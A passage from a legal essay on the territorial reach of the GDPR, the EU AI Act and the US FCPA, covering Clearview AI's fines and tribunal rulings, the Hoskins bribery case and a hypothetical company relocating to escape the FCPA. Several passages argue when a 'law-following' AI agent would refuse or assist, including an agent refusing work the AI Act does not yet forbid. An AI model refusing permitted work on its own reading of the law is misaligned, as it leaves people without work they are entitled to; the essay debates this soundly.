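In *Weltimmo* (2015), a company registered in Slovakia ran Hungarian-language websites advertising property in Hungary. The first month was free, and many advertisers then asked the company to delete their advertisements and data. The company kept them, billed the advertisers and passed their details to debt collectors. The Hungarian regulator fined it 10 million forints. The Court held that a company has an establishment wherever it carries on a real and effective activity, even a minimal one, through stable arrangements. Weltimmo had a representative, a bank account and a letter box in Hungary,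 and the Court left the Hungarian judges to apply the test. It added that if Hungarian law did not apply, the regulator could investigate the complaints but not impose a penalty.

*Google Spain* (2014) concerned the link between an establishment and the processing of personal data. A Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, complained that searches for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay social security debts. Google's California company ran the search engine, and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The Court held that the two activities were linked closely enough, because the advertising made the search engine profitable and the search engine gave the advertising its audience. Under this ruling, a company gains little by processing data in California if its sales office in Madrid sells the advertising that funds the service.

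Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* notes that an employee's presence in the EU does not by itself bring a company's data processing under the GDPR, because the processing has to belong to the work done there. For example, if an Indian company has one engineer in Lisbon who maintains its factory software, that does not bring its Indian payroll under the GDPR.

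A company can escape Article 3(1) by closing its European offices. Article 3(2) is meant for companies that have done so or never had any.

### Offering goods or services

Both halves of Article 3(2) require the person to be in the Union. Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)* explains that this means physical presence at the time, regardless of nationality or residence. A Brazilian tourist in Lisbon meets this requirement, but a Portuguese citizen in São Paulo does not.

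Article 3(2)(a) covers offers of goods or services to such people, including free ones. A website that Europeans can merely open is not an offer to them. The company must intend to serve people in the Union, and the EDPB looks for evidence of this such as:

- naming the EU or a member state in connection with the offer;
- paying a search engine to help people in the Union find the site, or advertising to them directly;
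- giving an address or telephone number for customers in an EU country;
- using a domain such as .de or .eu;
- using a language or currency that is not normal in the company's own country but is normal in a member state;
- mentioning customers from EU countries, or explaining how to travel from there;
- delivering goods to member states.

Collecting data from someone in the Union may not be enough to bring a company under the GDPR. In an EDPB example, an American on holiday in Europe downloads a news app made only for the American market. The GDPR does not apply because the app's maker is not targeting people in the Union. It does apply, however, to an American start-up with no European office if its city-mapping app offers Paris and Rome to tourists.

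A company could quickly change several of these signs, for example by switching its prices to dollars and removing its German-language pages. It would still be serving people in the Union if it kept shipping to Berlin.

### Monitoring behaviour

Article 3(2)(b) covers processing related to monitoring people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the Union. The GDPR does not define monitoring. Under Recital 24, part of its explanatory preamble, the test for monitoring includes whether people are tracked on the internet, including whether they might later be profiled to make decisions about them or predict their behaviour. The EDPB's examples of monitoring include advertising based on browsing habits, tracking with cookies, location tracking for marketing, CCTV and online diet advice based on personal data.

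The EDPB thinks the word "monitoring" implies that the controller has a specific purpose for collecting data and later reusing it, so it does not treat every online collection of data as monitoring. The outcome of many cases about companies that gather data in bulk depends on this point, as it largely did in the Clearview case below.

### The representative, transfers and the limit of delisting

A company covered only by Article 3(2) has no establishment in the Union for regulators to contact. Article 27 therefore requires it to appoint a representative in one of the member states where the people concerned are. Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR* (2018) explains that this requirement applies to processors as well as controllers. Occasional processing is exempt if it carries little risk and does not involve sensitive data on a large scale.

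The representative is mainly a point of contact. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the High Court in London held that a claimant could not sue a representative in place of the foreign company it represented. The Dutch regulator fined the website LocateFamily.com €525,000 in 2021 for having no representative. The site published people's addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge, and those who wanted their details removed had no European contact to ask. A company that ignores the GDPR will ignore Article 27 too, so the duty mostly helps regulators deal with companies that are willing to comply.

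Other rules cover data that a company sends abroad. A company established in the EU stays bound by the GDPR if it moves its database to Singapore, because Article 3(1) applies wherever the processing takes place. If it gives the data to a separate company there, such as a cloud provider or its own subsidiary, it also needs a legal basis for the transfer. That basis can be a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, such as the one for Japan. Otherwise the sender usually relies on standard contract clauses, in which the recipient promises European-style protection. The people whose data is transferred can enforce these clauses. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. It also required companies using standard clauses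 to check whether the law of the destination would prevent the recipient from complying with them.

Moving servers can therefore add to a company's duties. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to its American headquarters without proper safeguards. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access Europeans' data. The transfer rules do not apply when a foreign website collects data directly from a visitor in Spain because, in the EDPB's view, no exporter has sent it. In that case, only Article 3(2) can bring the website under the GDPR.

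In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice limited the territorial reach of the right, established in *Google Spain*, to have certain links removed from searches for one's name. The French regulator, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing such links only from its European sites. Google had offered to hide them from anyone searching from the country of the person who requested removal, whichever version of the site they used. The Court held that EU law requires removal from the versions for all member states, with measures that prevent or seriously discourage people in the Union from finding the links through other versions, but does not require removal worldwide. National authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020.

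The GDPR bound Google throughout *Google v CNIL*, and the question was how far one remedy, delisting search results, had to extend. The case therefore does not release foreign companies from the GDPR. A search agent could show the delisted links to a user in Canada without breaking the EU rule, but it would have to hide them from a user in Paris.

### Clearview AI's database and fines

Clearview AI is an American company that sells a search engine for faces. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) describes how it works. Its programs copy photographs from public web pages and discard those without a face. Other software turns each face into a long list of numbers, so that similar faces get similar lists. Clearview also keeps the web address, any caption and the name on a linked social media profile. A police officer uploads a photograph and gets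 back up to 120 similar ones, with links to the pages they came from.

Clearview's database held over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by about 75 million a day. By March 2026 it was said to hold more than 60 billion, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). Clearview did not ask the people in the photographs for consent.

Clearview had no office in Europe, but several regulators there found that it had broken data protection law and told it to stop.

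| Country | Fine announced | Amount | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | – |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | – |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | – |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million in 2023 for not showing that it had complied |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | up to €5.1 million if the breaches continued |

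The four EU fines come to €90.5 million, or €95.7 million with the extra French penalty. No regulator appears to have collected any of it. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, but the company did not object in time and so lost the right to appeal. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. The privacy group noyb accuses Clearview of ignoring the EU regulators, and in October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. An American court would be unlikely to enforce a foreign regulatory fine.

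Clearview did challenge the British fine. That case has produced the most detailed judgment anywhere on what it means to monitor people from abroad.

### The First-tier Tribunal's ruling

Britain kept a near copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The ICO fined Clearview, which appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, arguing among other things that the ICO had no jurisdiction. Clearview had offered free trials to a few British clients between June 2019 and March 2020, and they ran 721 searches, but by the time of the fine it was selling only to bodies outside the UK and the EU.

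In October 2023 the tribunal found that Clearview's clients monitored behaviour, because the search results could show where a person had been, what they were doing, whom they were with and whether the police had ever arrested them. Identifying someone would not have been enough on its own. The tribunal considered it "inevitable" that the database included people in the UK. It found that Clearview did not monitor anyone itself, because sorting faces by their measurements reveals nothing about behaviour, but that Clearview's work was closely enough related to its clients' monitoring to satisfy Article 3(2)(b).

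Clearview still won because the GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal held that these included policing and national security work for foreign states.

### The Upper Tribunal's reversal

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal accepted three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal and set aside the First-tier Tribunal's decision.

The exclusion for activities outside Union law only divides responsibility between the EU and its member states, so it does not cover a private company that works for foreign governments. Everyone in the case agreed that the GDPR did not apply to the foreign states themselves. But Clearview was not a state, and it had not proved that its private contractor clients were exercising state powers.

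Clearview was also monitoring people itself. The ICO's lawyer compared it to a hotel that leaves a camera recording in the lobby. The tribunal agreed that this is monitoring even if nobody watches the film, because the hotel records so that it can look if it needs to. Clearview's programs collected and sorted pictures of people so that its clients could look them up later. In one file that the tribunal examined, the pictures showed a man with the same child at different times, a possible partner, a handgun tucked into his belt or pocket, and more than one police mugshot. The programs had collected and sorted these pictures before any client asked about him.

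Even if Clearview did not monitor anyone, its data processing was related to its clients' monitoring, and Article 3(2)(b) does not require the same company to do the processing and the monitoring. The tribunal concluded that the law can apply to a controller because another controller does the monitoring. It relied partly on an EDPB example in which an American contractor maintains a Canadian developer's app that monitors people in the EU.

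Clearview's counsel argued that courts presume legislators do not try to bind foreigners who have no presence in the country, because doing so offends other states and is futile. The tribunal replied that legislators had expressly extended the GDPR abroad, so the presumption did not help her. She cited *Google v CNIL* as proof that data protection is territorial, and the tribunal answered that the Court of Justice had only followed the wording of the rules on delisting. She said that a supplier cannot know what its clients do. The tribunal accepted that Clearview might not know about a particular search, but said its marketing of the service as a tool for investigating people showed that it knew in general what its clients did. She also said that any British data in the search results was trivial in amount. The tribunal thought this might affect whether the penalty was proportionate, but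 not whether the law applied.

The First-tier Tribunal supported a wide reach partly because it worried that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by splitting collection and monitoring between two legal persons. The Upper Tribunal was not persuaded by this argument, because a company that delegates its own monitoring is still responsible for what its agent does. An independent supplier with its own business, like Clearview, is a harder case.

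The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and deserved the fine. Clearview obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds, mostly as Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO, describes them:

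1. whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK;
2. whether its processing counts because it relates to its clients' monitoring;
3. whether serving foreign states takes it outside the law.

According to Privacy International, Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that 190 of Clearview's 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the company says an order to delete British data could end its business.

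### Stopping sales is not always leaving

Clearview no longer had any British customers when the ICO fined it, but it was still collecting photographs of people in Britain, which is what matters under Article 3(2)(b). An online shop mostly uses data about its own customers, so blocking European customers also largely ends its use of Europeans' data. Clearview sells to police forces but collects photographs of the general public, so giving up its customers in a country does not end its use of data about people there.

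A Canadian court took a similar view in February 2026. According to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026), British Columbia's privacy law still applied to Clearview even though the company had stopped doing business in the province, because Clearview's business depended on systematically collecting information about people there.

Clearview said that it could not separate out the residents of British Columbia. Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reports that the judge pointed to what the company had done for Illinois. After settling a lawsuit under that state's strict biometric data law in May 2022, Clearview blocked photographs with Illinois location data from searches. It also stopped processing faces from pages with Illinois internet addresses or words such as "Chicago" in their web address. This filtering misses many images of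 Illinois residents. Clearview estimated that only 2 per cent of its images carried location data, and a photograph of a Chicago resident taken in Florida may contain no sign of Illinois.

Clearview built a filter for Illinois, whose courts could make it pay, but nothing similar for European regulators, who could not. An AI henchman would behave the same way. A law-following agent running the same scrapers would have to filter for Italy as well as Illinois, and stop collecting faces if it could not filter well enough.

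### An agent on Asian servers

Suppose a company in Singapore has no European office. Its AI agent, on servers in Singapore, reads the public posts of 10,000 people living in Spain and writes a profile of each person that predicts their health and spending. The customer is an insurance broker in Brazil.

Article 3(2)(b) applies because the people are in Spain, much of the behaviour they post about takes place there, and predicting what people will do is close to the core of what Recital 24 describes. The location of the servers makes no difference. Article 3(1) does not apply, because neither company has a European establishment. Article 3(2)(a) probably does not apply either, unless the broker plans to sell something to the people it is studying.

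Whether the GDPR applies is harder to decide when the agent does less. An agent that only collects the posts and files them by person, leaving the broker's staff to draw the conclusions, is still monitoring on the Upper Tribunal's reasoning, because it gathers and sorts the data so that somebody can profile people later. If the agent only cleans up a spreadsheet of posts that the broker collected, its work may still be related to the broker's monitoring. The law firm DAC Beachcroft takes the ruling to cover potentially any company whose processing "assists the monitoring of UK individuals in any manner". That may be too wide, because the tribunal was dealing with a database that existed only to serve its clients' investigations. A general translation service that once handled a file of Spanish posts is much less closely related to the monitoring.

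If the Brazilian customer is a police force, the GDPR does not apply to it, but on the Upper Tribunal's view the GDPR still applies to the Singapore company. Article 3(2) does not apply, however, if the agent profiles Spaniards living in Argentina based only on what they do there.

The Upper Tribunal's decision does not bind courts in the EU, and the Court of Justice has not decided whether a controller can come under Article 3(2)(b) through another controller's monitoring. So the legal answer is fairly secure for the first version of the example but unsettled for the spreadsheet version. A law-following agent that refused only where a court had clearly decided the point would refuse much less often than one that followed the regulators' guidelines.

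Even where the GDPR applies, it does not ban profiling. The company needs a legal ground for using the data and stronger grounds for health predictions. It usually has to tell people that it holds their data, let them object, and appoint a representative. A good agent would first ask the company to meet these requirements and refuse only if it would not. Anyone who had moved to Singapore to avoid the GDPR would presumably not meet them.

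Most breaches of the GDPR lead to administrative fines, so an agent built to obey only criminal law would write the 10,000 profiles.

### What exit looks like

A company that actually stops dealing with people in the Union escapes the GDPR, and many have done so. In 2018 the American advertising company Verve closed its European offices shortly before the law took effect, and Unroll.me, a service that organized people's email subscriptions, stopped serving users in the EU.

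In August 2018, the journalist Jeff South reported in Nieman Lab that more than 1,000 American news sites were unavailable in Europe, more than two months after the GDPR began to apply. About a third of the 100 largest American newspapers had blocked European readers, among them the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. These papers had few European readers and earned little from them, so blocking them was cheaper than complying. South's count covers only American sites at one point in time, and some of them later reopened to European readers.

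The best-known study of exit, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. It also estimated a model of which apps developers launch and which ones people use, to compare the long run with and without the law. In the model, the GDPR reduced both the benefit consumers get from apps and total app use by about a third.

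The estimate of exit rests largely on timing, and Google was also tightening its own app rules during this period. An app that disappears from the store has closed or moved to another channel, which is different from a developer blocking Europeans and carrying on elsewhere. Many of the apps that left may also have had few users. The sharp drop in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The study does not estimate the value of the privacy people gained.

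Other companies changed their practices instead of leaving. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Sites shared less data with outside technology companies after the GDPR took effect, even some sites that served audiences outside the EU and had no legal duty to change. One set of practices was probably simpler for their operators than two.

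A law-following AI would help with any of these exits, just as it would help a site block British visitors. EU legislators accepted this result when they tied the GDPR to people in the Union. Europeans lose a newspaper or an app, and the foreign company no longer has their data.

### The AI Act and the place where output is used

Under Article 2, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name, if they supply the Union, wherever they are based. It applies to deployers, who use AI systems in their work, if they are in the Union. It goes further than the GDPR by also covering providers and deployers in other countries if the output of their system is used in the Union.

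Suppose a Spanish employer hires a recruitment firm in India to rank job applicants, and the firm uses an AI system not sold in Europe. Because the ranking is used in Spain, the AI Act covers both the firm and the system's provider. According to the preamble, which gives a similar example, the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by having the work done abroad. The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, which would protect a provider whose customer sent a report to Madrid without warning. The rule can apply even when no personal data is involved and nobody is monitoring people in Europe.

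The AI Act does not reach as far as the GDPR in another respect. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet, which closely describes Clearview's business. But if Clearview sells only to police outside the Union and they use the results there, it supplies nothing to the Union and no output is used in it. The AI Act would then probably not cover Clearview until someone used a search result in Europe, whereas the GDPR covers it because of the faces in its database. Similarly, the Singapore agent's profiles of people in Spain fall under the GDPR, but the AI Act does not apply if the Brazilian broker uses them only in Brazil.

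The Act's heaviest duties, which cover high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, are also not yet in force. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission's proposal did not change the output rule. Until December 2027, an agent that refused to rank applicants for the Spanish employer because the Indian firm had not met the high-risk requirements would be refusing something the Act does not yet forbid.

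## The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the persons it binds

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) makes bribing foreign officials a crime, but only for certain companies and individuals. Whether it applies depends mostly on who pays the bribe, whereas the GDPR applies because of where the people in a database are. A company cannot change where those people are, but it can sometimes turn itself into one that the FCPA does not bind.

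Congress passed the Act after more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments abroad. It forbids corruptly paying, offering or promising a foreign official anything of value to influence an official decision or gain an improper advantage in winning or keeping business. The ban also covers payments to foreign political parties and candidates. The Act exempts payments that only speed up a routine task, such as processing a visa or connecting a telephone. It also allows payments that the written law of the official's country permits, but hardly any country's law permits bribery.

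### Issuers, domestic concerns and everyone else

The Act has a separate section for each of three classes.

- Issuers are companies that have registered securities in the United States or have to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers* covers them wherever they are incorporated. Siemens, a German company with shares listed in New York, paid American authorities $800 million in 2008.
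- Domestic concerns, under the U.S. Code's *§ 78dd–2*, are citizens, nationals and residents of the United States, and companies that are incorporated there or have their principal place of business there.
- Everyone else comes under the U.S. Code's *§ 78dd–3*. It applies to foreign people and companies only for what they do "while in the territory of the United States".

The rules for issuers and domestic concerns also cover their officers, directors, employees and agents, and stockholders acting on their behalf, whatever their nationality. "Agent" here means a person or company that acts for another, not an AI agent.

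Issuers and domestic concerns break the basic rule only if they use the mail or interstate commerce to further the bribe. Interstate commerce includes communication between the United States and any foreign country, so a phone call or email from abroad to New York is enough. In 1998 Congress added a rule without this requirement, but only for American nationals and companies organised under American law. Other issuers and domestic concerns are therefore not covered when they arrange a bribe wholly abroad.

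| Who pays or arranges the bribe | Does the Act apply if a call, email or payment to or from the US furthers the bribe? | Does it apply if everything happens abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Company incorporated in the US | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen, wherever they live | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign company listed in New York | Yes | No |
| Unlisted foreign company with its head office in the US | Yes | No |
| Foreigner who lives in the US | Yes | No |
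| Foreign officer, employee or agent of an issuer or domestic concern | Yes | No |
| Any other foreign person or company | Only if they act while in the US | No |

Companies face fines of up to $2 million for each violation, and individuals face fines and up to five years in prison. A company may not pay an employee's fine. The general sentencing statute used to fine AU Optronics $500 million also applies to bribery.

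### Subsidiaries and intermediaries

A foreign subsidiary of an American company is a foreign company. It does not break the Act by bribing a minister if it isn't an issuer itself, doesn't act in the United States and isn't an agent of its parent. According to the Second Circuit in *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), legislators repeatedly said that foreign entities beyond American reach were no great concern, because American companies would be liable for bribing through them.

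The parent is liable if it authorises the bribe or gives money to someone while knowing that some of it will go to an official. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, unless the person actually believes that no bribe will be paid. A manager therefore cannot escape liability by deliberately not asking what a consultant's unusually large fee is for. An issuer must also keep accurate accounts and proper financial controls, including at the subsidiaries it controls, so a bribe recorded as a "marketing expense" in Jakarta can put the parent in breach even if nobody at head office knew about it.

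The Act can apply differently to people in the same office. An American manager at an Indonesian subsidiary is a domestic concern, so the Act applies to her personally even though it does not apply to her employer. It applies to her Indonesian colleague only if he acts for the American parent or does something to further a bribe while in the United States.

The Justice Department has also claimed jurisdiction over foreigners whose only link to the United States is a bank transfer or email that passed through the country. Skadden's *Second Circuit Curtails Use* (2018) notes that the department asserted this theory in several settlements but that courts had hardly tested it. One judge did in 2011, when prosecutors charged a British man over a package he had posted from London to Washington. The judge held that he had not acted "while in" American territory. Such rulings are rare because most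 cases have involved large companies, which would rather settle privately than go to court (Deng, *The Second Circuit Limits the Extraterritorial Reach of the FCPA*, 2022).

### Lawrence Hoskins and the Tarahan power plant

The most important exception is the case of Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive at the French engineering group Alstom. Alstom's British subsidiary formally employed him, but from 2001 to 2004 he worked in Paris as a senior vice president for Asia, in a department that supported Alstom's businesses worldwide.

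The Second Circuit's *United States v. Hoskins* (2022) describes the scheme. Alstom's American subsidiary, based in Connecticut, led a bid for a $118 million contract to build a coal-fired power plant in Tarahan, Indonesia. It wanted to bribe an Indonesian member of parliament and officials of the state electricity company through a consultant. Managers rejected one candidate because his closeness to the politician would make the bribery too obvious. They hired Pirooz Sharafi, who was based in Maryland, for 3 per cent of the contract, about $3.5 million.

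Officials at the electricity company doubted that Sharafi would pay them. At a meeting in Jakarta that Hoskins attended, the managers cut Sharafi's share to 1 per cent and gave 2 per cent to a second consultant, Azmin Aulia. Aulia then complained that he would have to pay the bribes years before he was paid himself. Hoskins suggested a better payment schedule and asked Frédéric Pierucci, the Alstom manager in charge of the bid, for the "all clear". Hoskins emailed and called colleagues in the United States but did not travel there during the scheme.

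A grand jury indicted him in 2013. Prosecutors argued that he had been an agent of the American subsidiary and that, even if he had not, he had conspired with it and helped it commit its crime. The trial judge rejected the second theory, and the government appealed before trial.

Under ordinary criminal law, the government would probably have won. A getaway driver is guilty of bank robbery without entering the bank, and people can conspire to commit crimes that they could not commit alone. But courts make an exception when Congress has deliberately left a group unpunished. In *Gebardi* (1932), the Supreme Court considered a statute against transporting women across state lines for immoral purposes. Congress had set no penalty for a woman who merely agreed to go, so the Court held that prosecutors could not convict her of conspiring to transport herself.

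The Second Circuit found a similar intention in the FCPA. The Act covers almost every combination of nationality, place and connection with an American company. The "single, obvious omission" is a foreigner who acts outside the United States and not on behalf of an American company or person. The Act's history supported this reading. An early draft would have relied on conspiracy law to punish individuals, but the Carter administration objected that foreigners needed clear rules, and Congress listed the people it meant to cover. The court also relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality.

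The Second Circuit's 2018 ruling closed off a route to prosecution. *Second Circuit Curtails Use of Conspiracy and Complicity Statutes in FCPA Actions* (Junck, Klein and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one the Justice Department had used against foreigners with no other link to the United States. Judge Gerard Lynch joined the ruling, but stressed in a separate opinion (*United States of America v. Pierucci (Hoskins)*, 2018) that under the general conspiracy statutes alone, Hoskins would appear to be guilty.

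The government could still try to prove that Hoskins was an agent. In 2019 a jury convicted him on eleven of twelve counts, seven under the FCPA and four for money laundering. The trial judge then acquitted him on the seven FCPA counts, and in 2022 the Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one.

Both sides accepted the ordinary legal meaning of agency, in which the principal controls what the agent does. Prosecutors showed that Pierucci gave Hoskins tasks and that Hoskins asked him for approval. But Pierucci had not hired Hoskins, could not fire him and had no say in his pay. Hoskins could not sign contracts for the American subsidiary, and the subsidiary needed his approval for its consultants. The majority concluded that he supported the American company but was not under its control. Judge Raymond Lohier, in dissent, thought it was enough that the company could end his part in the project.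 Covington's *Ex-Alstom Exec's 2nd FCPA Acquittal Limits Agency Theories* (2022) argues that the decision places a heavy burden of proof on regulators who rely on agency.

The ruling favours foreign executives who rank above or alongside the American subsidiary, because they are the least likely to take orders from it. Pierucci, a Frenchman, did not have that protection because he had been an executive of the subsidiary. He pleaded guilty after the FBI arrested him in New York in 2013.

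The appeals court left Hoskins's money laundering convictions in place, and the trial judge had sentenced him to 15 months in prison. The money had gone from Connecticut to Maryland and on to Indonesia, and the trial judge held that a jury could reasonably find that Hoskins knew it would pass through the United States. A foreigner outside the FCPA's reach can therefore still commit an American crime by helping to move a bribe through an American bank.

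Courts elsewhere in the United States do not have to follow the Second Circuit. In the 2019 case of the Ukrainian businessman Dmitry Firtash, a federal judge in Chicago declined to follow it and allowed a conspiracy charge against foreigners outside the Act's three classes.

The Hoskins case complicates the idea of a law-following AI. The judges noted that the facts were essentially undisputed, yet the jury convicted Hoskins and the court acquitted him. An AI agent in his office with access to every email would not have been able to predict how American courts would classify him.

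A law-following AI would also have had to decide what makes an order illegal. Suppose Hoskins had told it to draft Aulia's new payment schedule. The FCPA did not forbid Hoskins to give that order, but the schedule helped the American subsidiary complete a crime. I think an agent should refuse here, because the rule that protected Hoskins concerned who could be punished for the bribe, and the bribe was still illegal. It was also a crime in Indonesia.

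### A company that leaves in stages

Suppose Halden, an invented maker of water pumps, is incorporated in Delaware, has its head office in Houston and lists its shares in New York. It wins contracts in a poor country by bribing officials in the water ministry, and it wants to escape the FCPA.

| Halden's step | Does the Act's bribery ban still apply to Halden? |
|---|---|
| 1. Delists its shares and stops reporting to the SEC | Yes, everywhere, because it is an American company |
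| 2. Reincorporates in Singapore | Yes, if a call, email or payment to or from the US furthers the bribe |
| 3. Moves its head office to Singapore | Only for what it does in the US, or as the agent of an issuer or domestic concern |
| 4. Sells through an independent foreign distributor | As after step 3 |

Delisting does very little to free Halden from the Act. Halden no longer has to follow the accounting rules, but as a Delaware company it is still a domestic concern, so the Act covers even a bribe it arranges wholly abroad. Delisting also does not remove liability for earlier bribes. Alstom left the New York Stock Exchange in 2004. Ten years later it pleaded guilty to breaking the accounting rules while it was still listed, and it paid $772 million.

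If Halden reincorporates in Singapore, the 1998 rule for conduct wholly abroad no longer covers it, but it is still a domestic concern because its principal place of business is in Houston. In practice the move hardly helps Halden avoid the Act, because managers in Houston can't run a bribery scheme abroad without calling or emailing someone there, and those calls and emails bring the scheme under the Act.

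Only the third step takes the company out of the Act. Halden is then in the same position as any other foreign company, but the Act still applies to its American staff. If the sales director is a US citizen living in Singapore, she commits a crime by approving a bribe, even though her employer does not. Any subsidiary left in Houston is also a domestic concern and breaks the Act if it pays a bribe.

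Now suppose Halden starts selling to an independent distributor, which resells the pumps to the ministry and pays the bribes. Halden used to give distributors a 10 per cent discount, but on a $10 million order it gives this one 25 per cent. The extra $1.5 million is enough to pay for the bribes. If Halden had done this while it was still an American company, the Act would have applied as long as its managers knew that a bribe was highly probable. An unexplained discount is good evidence that they did. After the move to Singapore, using the distributor gives the company very little extra protection. It might protect the American sales director, if she really believes that the distributor is honest.

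Premise 1, that the law attaches to something that does not move, is therefore weaker for the FCPA than for antitrust law or the GDPR. A company can change its listing, incorporation and head office, although moving a head office is expensive and few would do it just to pay bribes. People change nationality much less often, and it is doubtful whether an AI agent has one. If Halden's law-following AI considered only the FCPA, it would refuse to pay the ministry when the American sales director asked but might agree when her Singaporean colleague did.

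Bribery differs from an export cartel in that nearly every country forbids bribing its own officials, so the payment breaks the law in the country where the ministry is. An AI agent that took that law into account would refuse both of them, whether or not American law still applied after Halden's relocation.

### British and American laws that close some of the gaps

Under section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act 2010, by contrast, a company commits a crime if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew. Its only defence is that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The offence applies to British companies and to foreign ones that carry on part of their business in Britain, even if the bribe was unconnected to the British part and nobody involved was British.

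Halden's move to Singapore would not protect it from section 7 if it ran a sales office in London, but using the distributor might. An associated person is someone who performs services for the company, which includes employees, agents, subsidiaries and many contractors. The British government's guidance, which does not bind courts, suggests that a business that simply buys and sells goods may not qualify. The government also takes the view that a London listing or a British subsidiary does not by itself mean that a foreign company does business in Britain.

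The Airbus settlement shows how British and American bribery laws differ. In 2020 Airbus, which is registered in the Netherlands and has its main office in France, agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States over bribery and breaches of American arms export rules. Britain's share, €991 million, was entirely for failing to prevent bribery in Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ghana. The United States received the smallest share, and its prosecutors acknowledged that Airbus was neither an issuer nor a domestic concern and that they had limited jurisdiction over the bribery.

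The FCPA does not punish the foreign official who takes a bribe. In *United States v. Castle* (1991), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors could not avoid this limit by charging two Canadian officials with conspiracy, and the Second Circuit cited that decision in Hoskins's case. In December 2023 Congress passed the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which makes it a crime for a foreign official to demand or accept a bribe from an issuer, a domestic concern or anyone in American territory. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

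The new law doesn't add any companies to those the FCPA covers. An official who takes money from Halden of Singapore in his own country commits no crime under the new law. Even where the law applies, the United States still has to take custody of the official, who may be a serving minister in a country that will not extradite him.

### The pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14209, which paused much of the FCPA's enforcement. The Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) quotes the order's aim of preventing anyone from stretching the Act "beyond proper bounds" or using it against Americans for "routine business practices in other nations".

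According to Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Focuses FCPA Enforcement With New Guidelines* (2025), the order required the Justice Department to stop opening new FCPA cases unless the Attorney General made an individual exception, review all existing cases, and issue new guidelines. The pause was to last 180 days. In April prosecutors dropped their case against two former executives of the American technology company Cognizant, whom they had accused of authorising a bribe of about $2 million for a building permit in India.

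The new guidelines came out on 9 June, before the 180 days were over. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Issues Anticipated FCPA Enforcement Guidelines with Focus on US Interests* (2025) explains that prosecutors should focus on individuals and on bribery that identifiably harms American interests. New cases now need approval from the front office of the Criminal Division rather than the specialist Fraud Section. Bribery linked to drug cartels and other transnational criminal organisations became a priority, according to Subject to Inquiry's *After a Pause, DOJ's Updated FCPA Guidelines Focus on Cartels and TCOs* (2025). Nida, Reddy and colleagues point out that the guidelines let foreign authorities take the lead when a case does not significantly affect American interests.

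Enforcement resumed on a smaller scale. In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual for bribes in India after the company handed over $4.7 million in profits. In September a Florida jury convicted Carl Zaglin, who owned an American uniform business, of bribing Honduran officials. In October prosecutors added the parent company of Smartmatic, which makes voting machines, to an indictment over alleged bribes in the Philippines. In November a telephone company in Guatemala agreed to pay $118 million in a case that fits the new priorities well, since some of the cash for the bribes had allegedly come from drug trafficking. The SEC, which brings civil cases against issuers, appears to have brought no new bribery case between the order and the end of 2025.

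The order and the guidelines are policy on which cases prosecutors bring, and neither can make a bribe legal. Only Congress can change the Act, and the U.S. Code still contained the ban on bribery by issuers when a legal website checked it for updates on 12 July 2026. The three classes of persons the Act binds are the same as before the pause.

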